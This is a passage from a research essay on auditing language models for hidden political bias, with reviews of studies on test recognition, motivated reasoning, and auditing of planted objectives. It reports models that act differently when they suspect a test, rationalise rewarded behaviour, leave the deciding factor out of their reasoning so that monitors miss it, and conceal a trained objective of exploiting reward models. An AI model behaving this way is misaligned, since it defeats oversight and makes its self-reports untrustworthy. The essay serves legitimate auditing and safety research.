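How the tester counts refusals can also change the result. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measured how strongly models shift their answers towards a user's stated identity. For Google's Gemma on climate questions, the shift was 0.20 when refusals counted as missing and 0.69 when they counted as neutral answers, because Gemma mostly refused sceptical users. In the rumour test, a model that declines the most hostile requests about side A may seem to hedge less on the rest. The tester should report refusals, hedging in the completed articles, and a combined score that ranks refusals lowest.

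The report should also include the model's overall level of caution. Phan and colleagues point out that a model can appear balanced by being equally unhelpful to everyone. For example, a model that declines every article has no gap between the sides.

### When the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a bias test may treat the two parties more evenly than it would with ordinary users. The clearest sign of recognition is a remark in its chain of thought, such as a guess that someone will compare its answer with one about the other party. The tester can count these remarks and check whether the gap between the parties is smaller when they appear, though this misses cases where the model recognises the test without writing that down.

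To make the model less likely to recognise the test, the tester should put each request in a separate conversation and model it on real users' messages. Designs that show both sides at once can't avoid this risk, so a fair result from them is weaker evidence about everyday behaviour. The tester can also vary how much the request looks like a test. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* varied the evaluation labels shown to its models and measured how their behaviour changed. In the rumour test, some requests could mention a political fairness review and others look like ordinary work for a newsletter. An unbiased model would treat the two politicians equally in both cases.

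## Does a positive result show a hidden preference?

Not by itself. Suppose a model declines to criticise politicians from side A more often than those from side B. The gap grows in log-odds when the request includes a rumour, and the model objects to unverified claims mostly when they are about side A. It is tempting to conclude that the model prefers side A and hides it, but that takes four premises:

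1. The politician's side causes the gap.
2. The rumour widens the gap because it gives the model a reason to decline.
3. The model favours side A in general, not only in this kind of request.
4. The model cites the rumour in order to conceal that preference.

A careful test can establish that the side causes the gap, though some doubt about unequal risk remains. The premise about the rumour is less certain. If the model's training included many false rumours about side A, the model may have learned to be careful with rumours about that side. The tester can check this by trying other cover reasons, such as an insult or a privacy worry. If these also widen the gap, a special link between side A and rumours is a poor explanation.

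Testing the third premise requires a different request, because a model that declines to criticise side A may be protecting it or wary of it as a subject. The tester can also ask for praise of each side that includes an equally doubtful claim. A model that favours side A should decline to praise side B more often, while a model that is wary of side A should decline both to praise and to criticise side A more often. In the urn game, GPT-5.6 Luna looked more wary of Black reporters than hostile to them, because it trusted them when it assessed them at all.

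A positive result is weakest as evidence of concealment. It shows that the stated reason doesn't explain the gap, but not why the model gave that reason.

### Three explanations without a decision to hide

Training may have taught the model a rule to treat the two sides equally when a request looks like a test of political fairness, while an underlying lean still affects its decisions elsewhere. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports something similar for gender in credit decisions. Swapping explicit gender words showed little bias, but a test of the models' internals indicated more, and masculine and feminine names then revealed it. However, the names may have been a stronger cue, which would explain the difference without such a rule.

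If a model follows a rule that hides a bias, later training might weaken the rule. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found a stereotyping rate of 11.15% after training for reasoning, compared with 1.82% for the ordinary instruction-trained model. A weakened rule could explain the difference, but the reasoning training could also have strengthened the stereotypes themselves.

Alternatively, the model may have learned how people or programs will judge its responses. Developers often train models with a *reward model*, a program that scores responses. As *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes, a reward model scores only the text, so it can't distinguish real reasoning from a justification written afterwards. A refusal with a respectable reason may score well even if the model would have granted the matching request. Training could therefore teach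 a model to decline requests about side A only when it has such a reason. Of the three explanations, this is the closest to hiding, but the model need not have decided to hide anything.

Finally, an association that the model can't report may tip its decisions. These possibilities resemble the rule, reputation and gut feeling that could each produce Cunningham and de Quidt's cycle of choices.

The table gives predictions for a model whose gap was small without the rumour and large with it.

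| Change to the test | Rule that blocks obvious cases | Sensitivity to judging | Association the model can't report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the rumour, and imply the politician's side instead of naming it | A large gap appears | A gap may appear, because the bias is harder to notice | The gap stays small |
| Keep the rumour, and say that a reviewer will compare the reply with replies to similar requests | No change | The gap shrinks | No change |
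| Train the model to predict how edits affect its answers, then ask about the politician's side | No clear prediction | The model learns to report the effect | The model still can't report the effect |

The note about the reviewer must not mention politics or fairness, because that could make the case obvious and trigger the rule. The comparison group should get a note saying that a reviewer will read only that reply. Some models may fit more than one column, since a rule can block a bias only if the model has an underlying lean.

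### What happens when training rewards a bias?

Researchers can learn more about stated reasons by rewarding a behaviour themselves, because they then know where the behaviour came from. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, rewarded Llama 3 8B for one kind of answer, but not for any particular reasoning, and then instructed it to give the opposite kind. In one of their five settings, they rewarded the model for recommending a small immediate payoff, then told it to follow principles that favoured larger, later ones. In another, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, then told it to avoid harm. Each setting had about 230 training questions and 60 test questions, and the model went through the training questions ten times.

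As training continued, the models followed the new instructions less often and wrote more strained justifications for ignoring them. One model justified choosing the immediate payoff partly by writing that it might not need the later one in a year. The models did this whether training had rewarded caution or risk, so their justifications supported whichever behaviour had earned the reward.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated how strained the reasoning was on a five-point scale. One of the researchers rated 50 of the same responses and gave the same score 27 times and a score within one point 46 times. But Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once. In four of the settings, the main prompt also told the model to state its preferred answer before considering the principles, which encourages after-the-fact justification. Without that step, the models obeyed more often, but in most settings they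 still became less obedient with training.

A weak reviewer can also do worse when it sees the justification. In a growing number of cases, a small monitoring model flagged the violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. The larger Gemini model made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, rewarded something closer to a group bias. Their models divided one point between two responses that people had judged equally good, one labelled as Gemini's and the other as Claude's. The reward was highest when the model gave 0.9 to Gemini's response. After training, three models favoured Gemini in 93–100% of cases, while models rewarded for equal scores never did.

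The biased models' reasoning rarely mentioned who had written the responses. A monitor that read this reasoning scored at most 0.04 on a detection scale where 1 is perfect. Across this task and two others, the monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the faulty reward. The reward depended only on the outputs and gave no bonus for hiding the bias. A model can therefore learn to leave the deciding factor out of its reasoning without being trained to conceal it.

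Yan and Hewitt then had another model work out what the reward favoured and included that description in half of the training attempts. This taught the models to state the rewarded behaviour, and the monitor flagged 85% of the bad outputs. But all three judging models still favoured Gemini every time. The monitor also wrongly flagged more of the models that had learned to score fairly.

A biased reward doesn't always distort a model's reasoning. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes small models that learned from such a reward to favour answers in a certain position. Their reasoning sometimes reached the right answer, but they then chose the option in the rewarded position. This mismatch occurred at rates of about 29% and 19% in the two most affected models. In one response, the model explicitly rejected option A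 and then chose it. A reviewer could catch this kind of bias from a single response, because the response gives no neutral justification for the choice.

If a model decides on an answer first and justifies it afterward, there should be traces of the decision before the reasoning begins. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for these traces in *Catching rationalization in the act* by giving three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They trained a *probe*, a classifier that uses a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would switch its answer to match the hint. They excluded responses that mentioned the hint.

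Before the models wrote any reasoning, the probes scored 65–82% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. After the reasoning, the probes did better than a monitoring model that read all of it. This suggests the models were often leaning towards the hinted answer before they wrote a justification. But a probe might partly be recognising hard questions, on which any hint is more persuasive, and Mirtaheri and Belkin have not shown that the signals it uses cause the models to switch to the hinted answer.

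### Can auditors find a bias that researchers planted?

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and conceal that objective, then asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated investigator solved the same problem in 13% of attempts, or 42% when it pooled the findings of many parallel runs. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were essential, and most outside auditors of commercial models have neither.

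*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models. The model learned, for example, to add unnecessary film recommendations and to write probabilities as odds as well as percentages. When a user asked about its use of odds, an early version explained that reward models favoured them. After being trained to conceal its objective, the model said it found odds a helpful way to express probabilities.

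In this case, the model gave a neutral reason in place of one it had been able to give before. Questioning the concealing model then revealed almost nothing. One internal feature was active when the model exploited the flaws, but it was also active on text about chemistry and technology, so an auditor who didn't already know the answer might have overlooked it.

*AuditBench* contains 56 models, each trained not to admit to one of 14 planted behaviours. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An automated investigator questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. Its success rate was 35.5% with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had the model continue many pieces of raw text. Tools that read or changed the model's internals did less well than that. One of them, which pushed the model towards honesty, cut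 the success rate to 22.3%, partly because it led the model to admit to faults it didn't have. On the hardest group of models to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

Another planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating other users normally. The investigator rarely found this through ordinary chat. When it used a tool that had the model write the user's messages too, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator identified the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models. Counterfactual pairs would probably have exposed this bias too, but only if the tester had thought to vary the user's employer.

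Auditors also detect biases more easily when models mention them openly. *How to train your model organism* describes audits of 163 models with planted biases about race, gender or age in medical answers. How often a model cited its bias in its reasoning correlated at 0.79 with how well a black-box audit recovered that bias. The auditor did worst on age, the bias that models cited least. Pushing one of these models towards honesty made it invent a mention of the drug lithium. In one attempt, the auditor put all its remaining effort into this false lead and never tested the patient's age.

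A clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden bias. Suppose half of all models have one, and an audit detects 35.5% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A clean result lowers the chance of a hidden bias only from 50% to about 40%, while a positive result raises it to about 88%.

The 5% is an assumption, because every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark gives no false-alarm rate. In a smaller test, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. Biases that emerge from ordinary training may also be harder to find than planted ones, which tend to leave a distinct trace inside the model.

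Models may be able to report some associations that seem unreportable if they are asked in a better way. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known behaviours to train an add-on that makes a model describe its own behaviours when asked. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time on *AuditBench* with this add-on, compared with 53% for the next best method. The copy of Marks and colleagues' model reported 16 of its 52 behaviours, up from 2, but never stated the underlying objective. Even a very small add-on helped, which suggests that much of the information was already in the model. The add-on also makes models report behaviours that they don't have, so these reports need checking with counterfactual pairs.

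### Does a model have a motive?

Describing a result with words such as "motive" and "excuse" can overstate what an experiment has shown. In the human theory, an excuse protects someone from guilt or blame, but a larger gap in refusals doesn't show that a model feels guilt, wants anything or has a self-image to protect. "Excuse" also suggests that a model will look for another one if the tester takes the first away, which may be true but needs to be tested.

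Researchers disagree on what makes a model's reasoning "motivated". Howe and Carroll borrow the term from psychology for reasoning that works towards a desired outcome, and have a judge look for signs of it in the text. Mirtaheri and Belkin apply it whenever a hint changes the model's answer to match the hint. If a model weighs a hint sensibly and switches to the answer it suggests, its reasoning is motivated under Mirtaheri and Belkin's definition but might look genuine to Howe and Carroll's judge. If the model argues badly for an answer it would have given without the hint, the judge could call its reasoning motivated even though it doesn't meet Mirtaheri and Belkin's definition.

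An auditor can argue that the cause of the bias doesn't matter, because the behavioural pattern is enough. A user who can't get an article about side A is worse off whether the cause is a motive, a rule or an association. Cunningham and de Quidt's "implicit preference" is already a purely behavioural term. An auditor can report the gap, the conditions under which it grows and the fact that the stated reason doesn't explain it. A developer can then decide from these facts that the model isn't ready for release.

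That reply is convincing for detecting a bias, but fixing one requires knowing its cause. If a rule blocks the bias only in obvious cases, the developer can retrain the model on examples where the political side is implied or mixed with other considerations. Sun and colleagues reduced bias with similar training on race. The model's underlying lean may still affect cases that the new examples don't cover.

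If the model is responding to how its answers will be judged, penalising poor explanations could teach it to write better cover reasons. Scoring the responses to both sides together would make more sense, because a one-sided refusal would then lose reward however good its explanation sounded. If the bias comes from an association instead, the developer could rebalance the training data or edit the model's internal representation, as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender. Training the model to explain itself more openly may leave its decisions unchanged, as it did with the preference for Gemini. Removing a faulty reward may not be enough either, since some models that had learned to favour a position still showed a mismatch between reasoning and answer after retraining with an unbiased reward.

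The cause also affects how far to trust the model on other subjects. A badly set threshold for rumours is weak evidence about the model's honesty, but deliberate concealment would be a reason to doubt everything it reports about itself. It would be good evidence of concealment if a model gave the true reason in some conditions and a false one when the truth would put it at a disadvantage. The copy of Marks and colleagues' model nearly provided this evidence, because its earlier version had given the real reason for its odds. Outside auditors can rarely compare versions of a commercial model in this way, because only the developer has the earlier ones.
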